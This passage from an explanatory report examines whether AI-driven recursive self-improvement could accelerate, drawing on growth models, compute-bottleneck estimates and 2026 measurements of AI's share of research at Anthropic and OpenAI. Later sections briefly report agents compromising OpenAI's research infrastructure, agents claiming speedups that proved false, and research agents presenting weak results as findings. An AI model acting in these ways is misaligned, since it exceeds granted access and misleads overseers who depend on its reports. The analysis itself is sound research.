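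Their data end in March 2025, and compute may explain less of the progress since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

### Improvements that need large computers

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions produced this gain. They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change to the modern design, improved it 7.9-fold. With generous allowances for improvements the researchers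 hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain was still under 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text in order and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The transformer, which replaced them, can connect any two words in a passage directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at the lower of the two standards they compared, and 29 times as much at the higher. If the trend continues to the size of a typical notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage reaches about 350-fold.

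The other change that mattered more at larger scales was the correction of a formula that many developers followed until 2022, which made models too large for the amount of text they learned from. The correction made little difference in small runs but saved a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Together with the transformer, it accounts for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Those gains total 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

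If this is right, the yearly estimates don't mean that researchers found a threefold improvement every year. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, each larger run would have increased the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and the usual method would have recorded steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one recent design improves by 63 per cent a year when they compare it with LSTMs, and not at all when they compare it with ordinary transformers.

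The 350-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from LSTM runs of less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger. The researchers also say that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs better, and their experiments leave out reasoning models and most of the recent work on data. Epoch AI's earlier *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimated the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

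The result is discouraging for a programmer with little compute. In a training run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which a gaming card could finish in a couple of minutes, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, compared with about 32-fold from better hardware over the same time. The programmer might also fail to recognise a great idea. If a new design needs 10 per cent more compute than the old one in a small test but half as much in a large run, someone who can run only the small test will reject it.

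*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, AI capability would eventually stop rising, however good the algorithms became. The paper also suggests that an AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips might instead look for improvements that make small training runs work better, as university laboratories already do.

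Better data might be one of those improvements. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text helps small models most, because they have little room for useless material. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told them that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. An agent could do that in much the same way as it speeds up a program.

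## How improvement can feed on itself

An optimising compiler makes programs faster, and since it is a program itself, a programmer can run it on its own source code. In 2008 Yudkowsky used this example to explain why a program that improves itself usually stops improving. The first pass produces a faster compiler. Optimisation changes a program's speed but not what it does, so the faster compiler makes the same changes as the original, and the second pass produces the same compiler again.

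He allowed for one exception. A compiler might have more possible improvements to try than time to try them, and then a faster version would get further. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and 20 per cent more searching brings 20 per cent more improvement. Measured against the original speed, the gains add up to

20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + … = 25%

Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so after three passes the gains are close to zero. The process would keep going only if each gain led to another at least as large.

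Yudkowsky's other example was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. EURISKO used rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", to design computer chips and fleets for a war game called Traveller. It became Traveller champion without having played a person before. Some of its rules proposed new rules and could also change themselves, so EURISKO could improve its own way of improving. Its progress still stalled, even though Lenat stepped in to remove bad rules.

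Yudkowsky thought EURISKO failed because it changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures, with no equivalent of the abstract understanding that lets people skip most bad ideas without trying them. Lenat had his own explanation, which led him to spend the following decades on Cyc, a hand-built store of everyday knowledge. EURISKO is weak evidence for either view. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, says its writer knew of nobody who had confirmed Lenat's results, and asks how much of the success was Lenat's own.

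For improvement to feed on itself, each gain has to make the next discovery easier. Speed alone doesn't help a program that has already found everything it can. Yudkowsky guessed that a computer mouse might make someone 10 per cent better at various kinds of work, including computer science, but the mouse doesn't design a better mouse. The economist Robin Hanson objected that modern office tools help far more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools counts. By that test, the agent's graphlet counter added nothing to further improvement, while AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini added a little.

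According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected that a process good at developing other processes would either stall or improve at a runaway pace if someone applied it to itself. He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely.

### A model of the loop

Unlike a compiler, an AI researcher doesn't have a fixed list of improvements to work through. It will probably find more improvements if it has more time, but later ones tend to take more work than earlier ones. A simple growth model compares these two effects.

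Let *A* be AI software efficiency and *K* the cumulative research input, meaning all the work that researchers have done so far. With suitable units,

*A* = *K*<sup>*r*</sup>

The exponent *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is 2, for example, doubling the total research done so far makes AI software four times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input arrives at a rate proportional to *A*:

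d*K*/d*t* = *cA*

where *c* is a constant. The effect on the pace of progress follows in three steps.

1. To double *A*, the researchers must multiply *K* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the one before.
2. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do that work.
3. The time for each doubling is therefore the time for the previous one multiplied by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>−(*r*−1)/*r*</sup>.

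(The number of AI researchers also grows during each doubling, but it grows in the same proportion every time, so the ratio stays the same.)

The table starts from 100 units of past research.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the first doubling | 78 units | 169 units |
| Work for the second doubling | 139 units | 455 units |
| Increase in work | 1.78× | 2.69× |
| Change in time, with twice as many researchers | 0.89× | 1.35× |
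| Time for ten doublings, compared with the first | 6.3× | 53× |

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes three months, ten doublings take about 19 months and make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and ten doublings take more than 13 years. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes three months.

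Developers could run a very large number of AI researchers from the start, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. A developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model about 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. Each copy would need 10 times as much compute to run, so the developer could run 10 times as many copies. However, the first AI able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

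### Estimating *r*

Nobody has yet seen AI do all the research on a fixed set of chips, so estimates of *r* come from human research. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. For efficiency growth in algorithms generally, Eth and Davidson use Sherry and Thompson's figure of 28 per cent a year, which is for the median algorithm family on very large problems. For research input, they use American programming jobs, which grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which grew 20- to 25-fold. These give growth of about 7 per cent a year, so *r* is about 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this result, and rightly, since most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm.

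Researchers at Epoch AI made more careful estimates of *r* for particular kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden report values from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for one class of problem solvers, with linear programming at 1.1. The best data are for training image-recognition systems, where *r* is about 1.4. A preliminary analysis suggested a somewhat higher value for language models.

These estimates depend heavily on how research input is counted. If the relevant workforce grew twice as fast as the count used in the estimate, the true *r* is half the estimate. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the improvement credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments, which wouldn't be possible on a fixed set of chips. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time a new size of computer became available, and on fixed chips they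 would stop finding new ones this way.

Another problem is that most of the data measure the compute needed for training, while the calculation depends on how many copies of an AI the same chips can run. If someone finds a way to reach the same ability with a model half the size, trained on half the text, training takes a quarter of the compute but running a copy takes half. Estimating *r* from training compute can therefore make it up to twice as high as it should be for this purpose. On the other hand, efficiency figures leave out new abilities, which may matter more than having extra copies.

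Eth and Davidson raised their estimate of *r* to account for new abilities and for improvements that multiply together, which put it between 1 and 4. To allow for fixed hardware, they then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

Davidson and Houlden later set out their own adjustments one by one. They count software as having doubled whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies of the AI would.

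| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes the AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Later stages of development, such as fine-tuning, bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new sizes of hardware bring easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Researchers have made more of the easy improvements by about 2030 | 1.2 |

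Several of these steps are judgements based on little data, and the final *r* is close enough to 1 that a modest error could change the conclusion. For example, Davidson and Houlden double *r* in the first adjustment because small machine-learning experiments suggested a multiplier of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With all their other adjustments unchanged, the final *r* would be about 1.0 using 1.7 and about 1.5 using 2.5. Their simulation uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress at first speeds up.

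The equation itself might also be wrong. Eth and Davidson defend it partly by analogy with products such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. They accept that this evidence is indirect, because manufacturers also learn from making things, not only from research.

### Simulating fixed chips

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's compute never grows, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The simulation then draws four numbers at random, many times over:

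| What varies | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jump in the speed of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more researchers working at once, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first jump is far smaller than 900 because labour is only one input to research. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of software progress depends on researchers' thinking and half on compute for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast would speed up progress by √30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers would speed it up by only about 2.8 times, because people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Together, these changes would make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures of 10 to 28. Davidson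 and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

The number *p* measures how much a sudden increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress. Doubling their number makes progress 2<sup>*p*</sup> times as fast, which is only 1.23 times at the median. The simple model above assumes that *p* is 1. In the simulation, each doubling takes

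2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

times as long as the one before. So *r* still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but a small *p* makes either change much gentler. If *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling is only about 3 per cent shorter than the last, and ten doublings take 8.6 times as long as the first. If *r* is 0.7, each is 9 per cent longer, and ten take about 15 times as long. Yudkowsky's choice between stalling and running away looks much less sharp with these numbers, since progress could stay near its starting pace for quite a while.

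The simulation reduces *r* after every doubling, until *r* reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. The results measure overall progress, including recent gains from using more compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent progress, so making three years' worth of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

The last column of the next table leaves out the feedback loop. It takes the first jump from the same range, then assumes that the speed stays constant after that jump and that software never reaches its limit.

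| Progress at recent rates | Time taken | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the speed never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the simulation gives almost the same chances as a calculation without feedback. Some runs accelerate while others slow down or reach the limit, and these effects seem to roughly cancel out. Whether a company gets three years of progress in one year therefore depends mostly on the first jump, which Davidson and Houlden estimated largely from surveys and judgement. Feedback matters much more for short bursts, since it doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months.

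For ten years of progress to happen in one year, software would have to improve 20 times as fast as it has recently. To reach that speed from the median first jump, *r* would have to stay above 1 for a long time, which is possible only if software is still very far from its limit. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

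If a runaway happened, Eth and Davidson expected AI software to be doubling every few days soon after AI took over the research. If progress fizzled out instead, they thought AI might still improve about as fast as it does now for a year or so without any new chips.

### The time each round takes

In the simple model with *r* at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 9.2 times the length of the first. If the first took three months, AI software would become infinitely efficient in a little over two years. Nobody expects this, because software would reach its limit first. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that the model treats improvement as continuous, while real improvement comes in rounds, because an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help.

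Improvement in AI can feed on itself, as sound does when a microphone picks up a loudspeaker's output and the speaker plays it back louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second, whereas a round of AI development can take months. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into a year, so efficiency can't become infinite in that time, however much each round adds.

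Progress could still accelerate greatly. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first four rounds multiply the software's efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Efficiency would rise about 33,000-fold in a year. The average doubling time would fall from three months in the first round to 11 days in the fourth, even though the rounds stayed the same length. Forethought considers this kind of growth, which keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite, the normal case for a feedback loop that works in rounds.

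Developers can shorten the rounds by using some of their efficiency gains for faster training. For example, Eth and Davidson write that a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could train three times as fast and still have a 10-fold gain left for a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which training time had to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled, and the results hardly changed. But this works only while training time can keep falling, and Forethought expects it to reach a minimum eventually.

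Forethought also points out that these models mostly describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. It treats them as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also make AI more intelligent. But if Tadepalli is right that more copies can't make up for a lack of ability, counting copies could make the models too optimistic.

### When AI does only part of the research

The loop can start before AI can do everything a researcher does. If AI takes over some of the work, people can spend the time they save on the rest. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time, researchers get through their work 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. The right-hand column of the table uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that only half of software progress depends on researchers' thinking.

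| Share of research time that AI takes over | Speed of the researchers' work | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.4× |
| 80% | 5× | 2.2× |
| 90% | 10× | 3.2× |
| 99% | 100× | 10× |

If AI did 80 per cent of a company's work, the company's software would improve only about twice as fast as before. To go much faster, the company would have to automate some of the remaining 20 per cent. Much of the effect comes as automation nears 100 per cent, because going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the speed of the researchers' work, just as going from nothing to 50 per cent does.

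Even these figures overstate the speedup from partial automation if someone counts tasks instead of time, because AI tends to take over the easier tasks first. If 80 per cent of the tasks took only 40 per cent of the researchers' time, automating them would make the work about 1.7 times as fast. If people then spent a tenth of their original working time checking what the AI had done, the speedup would fall to about 1.4 times.

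The calculation assumes that every kind of work remains necessary in the same proportion. Researchers may be able to change the proportions by doing more of the work that has been automated. For example, someone without time to think carefully about which small experiment to run could have agents prepare all of them, if there is enough compute. Partial automation would then help more than the table indicates.

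*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for the loop to sustain itself while people still do some of the work. Growth will accelerate if making AI software 1 per cent more efficient raises the amount of efficiency gained each month by more than 1 per cent, with no extra people or compute. Past discoveries affect this rise directly by making later ones easier or harder, and more efficient software adds to it by making AI more capable, which speeds up research.

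For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the AI becomes 0.4 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent of capability adds 1.5 per cent to the pace of discovery. The total is

0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1 per cent

and progress accelerates. If a shortage of human judgement cuts the 1.5 to 1, the total falls to 0.9 per cent, and progress slows down unless the company adds people or chips. So the loop can sustain itself before AI does all the research, and it can also fail to do so afterwards, if discoveries become hard enough to find. The paper estimates that one more point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, against a rough current figure of 9 per cent.

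Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual start, in which AI at first makes software progress 10 per cent faster and the boost grows for five years until it reaches the full first jump. The chance of getting ten years of progress in one rises from under a fifth to about a third. They think the chance is higher because this simulation starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so they gave it a median *r* of 1.7 instead of 1.2. But an early start also makes the arrival of full automation less dramatic. If AI speeds up software progress 10-fold before it can do all the work, it will have made many of the easier improvements by then.

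## What slows the feedback, and what had been measured by late 2026

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training a model, so a company that can't get more chips can run only a limited number of tests. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by assuming that half of software progress depends on compute for experiments. Critics think a shortage of compute would slow the feedback loop much more than Davidson and Houlden assumed.

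### Experiments need chips

The critics accept that AI researchers might plan experiments better than people do. But they argue that once the planning was as good as possible, AI researchers could learn more only by running more experiments. The easy discoveries would already have been made, so each new one would take more experiments, and progress on the same chips would slow.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that depend on each other. Let *L* be research labour, *K* compute and *Y* the pace of progress, with all three equal to 1 today:

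*Y* = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and with *K* fixed at 1 the pace of progress cannot exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and progress has a maximum speed whenever σ is below 1.

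| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 0 | 32× | 316× | None |

Epoch AI has made the objection using an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, if this estimate applied to AI, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only about six times as fast as it is today.

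Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) looked at what AI companies buy. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can use compute in place of researchers should respond by buying much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio about the same.

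One study used data on headcounts, wages, chip prices and compute from 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Compute per employee had risen so fast that the study's estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use six times as much compute per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu then counted large experiments instead of raw compute, because an experiment may be useful only if it is fairly close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. For example, if compute gets 30 per cent cheaper in a year and the largest run grows fivefold, an experiment of the same relative size costs 3.5 times as much. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow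 negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

So the two counts lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate with a fixed supply of chips, as long as discoveries don't become too hard to find. If σ is below 1, AI software can improve at an explosive rate only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of people would make progress faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

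They repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Version | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in the last row the raw-compute estimate falls below 1, which implies that progress has a maximum speed. The estimate for large experiments has a worse problem, because their only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI's research used a third as much compute as its training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, so the number of large experiments never changes in their data. It is hard to learn from such figures how companies respond to the price of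 experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson wrote the Forethought note in response to Epoch AI, a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper came out. He objects that in studies of factories, the ratio of workers to machinery varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Those studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer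 was six times.

Davidson also points out that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A critic can reply that the number of large experiments stays the same, because the company will use the same gains to train larger models. Davidson says that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous ten years, so the world could run fewer large experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good answer to the claim that large experiments are indispensable. It is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best algorithms show their full value only in large training runs, because the growth of those runs would then have produced part of the progress.

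The formula also assumes that today's mix of researchers and chips is a sensible starting point. A company with all of today's chips and only one employee, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual, would be a poor one. If we set that company's pace to 1 and apply the figure from manufacturing, the formula implies that it could never become more than six times faster, but hiring a normal staff would speed it up by more than that. In real AI companies, compute has grown faster than staff, so they may be shorter of good researchers than the formula assumes.

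Davidson thinks a maximum speed below 10 times today's is implausible, and he has doubts about anything below 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about how they could use unlimited thinking to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code. His preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, and he expects the exact value to matter little at first, but in the table the two ends of that range already differ by a factor of three with 1,000 times the labour. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (compute times software efficiency) by at least 100,000 in under a year.

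### Harder ideas and the rest of the economy

Discoveries also get harder to find, though Eth and Davidson reply that a growing number of AI researchers could more than make up for this, as in the growth model when *r* is above 1. But *r* is an average and can hide wide variation. If AI can improve only some of the algorithms a system relies on, the remaining ones limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

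*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this pattern a growth spurt. Progress accelerates while AI improves the parts of the work it is good at, then stalls because the other parts hold it back. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results can be checked with few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Fast code is therefore a likely source of a spurt, particularly because utilisation has a ceiling that limits the gains.

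Hanson's doubts about runaway improvement are broader. In his debates with Yudkowsky, he argued that very large innovations are rare and that progress mostly comes from many small ones, which people across the economy make and then sell to or copy from one another. He thought a project that tried to improve itself in isolation would soon fall behind because it would be competing with everyone else's combined efforts.

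The philosopher Magnus Vinding similarly argues that people achieve what they do largely because they can use tools and knowledge that millions of others maintain. Nobody could build a modern computer alone. On this view, making one component much smarter wouldn't remove its dependence on the others. Computers have also helped design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

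Neither Hanson nor Vinding shows that the loop must fail inside an AI company. Such a company could run a million copies of its best AI researcher, which no earlier company could do with its best engineer, and the copies could divide up the work and share results much as an economy does. The history of AI algorithms also only partly fits Hanson's account. Gundlach and colleagues found many small improvements, but two changes accounted for most of the gain they could reconstruct.

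AI progress can also speed up through the economy, as more capable AI brings in more money to pay for the chips and data that improve it further. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. This loop is slower than one that runs on software alone, because it requires new factories and data centres, but it can continue even if a shortage of experiments stops the software loop.

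### Research judgement

An agent can time a program thousands of times a day, but there is no automatic test of whether a research question is worth asking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional credit for chips and full access to the web. The papers weren't public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would any other submission.

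Both rejected it, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the ones the human authors had followed. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

Both agents also gave up too soon, dropping their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finishing with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These systems never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to what they had already written.

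Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways. They haven't yet reported results for newer models such as Opus 5.

They chose expert reviewers because ordinary conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. AI-written papers have sometimes passed such reviews, including one of three that an automated system submitted to a workshop in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

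Anthropic's evidence is more favourable to AI. The company compared decisions that its models and its researchers made in AI research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Making one good decision is easier than steering a project for six days, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

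### Waiting for machines and people

Training time limits how quickly one round of improvement can follow another, but AI can shorten the human work around a training run. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model leaves this out.

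Some delays come from checking code. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the people who reviewed it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic could have Claude do more of the reviewing, but agents have reported speedups that turned out to be false, so a company might reasonably want a person to keep reviewing the code.

Companies may also slow down deliberately, which Davidson and Houlden's simulation doesn't allow for. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the newest models it planned to release. In August it added further restrictions to its model Astra because the model's hacking abilities might be dangerous. OpenAI's *Research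 acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute, so the restrictions slowed work on the most capable model but left few chips idle.

Outside opposition could limit the supply of chips. In the first three months of 2026, local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. A shortage would matter most if the critics are right about experiments, because better software then couldn't make up for the missing compute.

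### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely on its own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at the fifth level, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at or above the fourth level, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

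*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. An independent assessor might have rated the work differently.

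Even with an accurate rating, we wouldn't know how much faster the research had become. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none. People would get through their work 1.35 times as fast, and on Davidson and Houlden's assumption about compute, software would improve 1.16 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks it shares with people, or smaller, because somebody has to supervise this work. In August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

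OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

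OpenAI accepts that hours of agent work are a poor measure of research. An agent can spend a whole night on something useless, so the company also used an AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

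Researchers at OpenAI were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the increase isn't all due to agents. Attendance fell at some teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, though it expects progress to rise by less than these numbers.

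### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, estimates the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of AI software efficiency divided by that of research input. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Call this *x*.
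3. The number of points AI gains when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. This is roughly 6.5.

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* > 0.15

The previous section's requirement of 15 per cent per point comes from this. The current figure of 9 per cent depends on comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is roughly 4. At the required 15 per cent per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

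Fourfold is probably too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately, and raises this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic report. In METR's survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the true figure at Anthropic is 2, each point on the index adds only about 4 per cent.

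However, the 15 per cent requirement is also uncertain, because it assumes that efficiency triples each year, which is one of the lower estimates for language models. The next table repeats the calculation with higher estimates from earlier in the report, leaving the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly growth in AI software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
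| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

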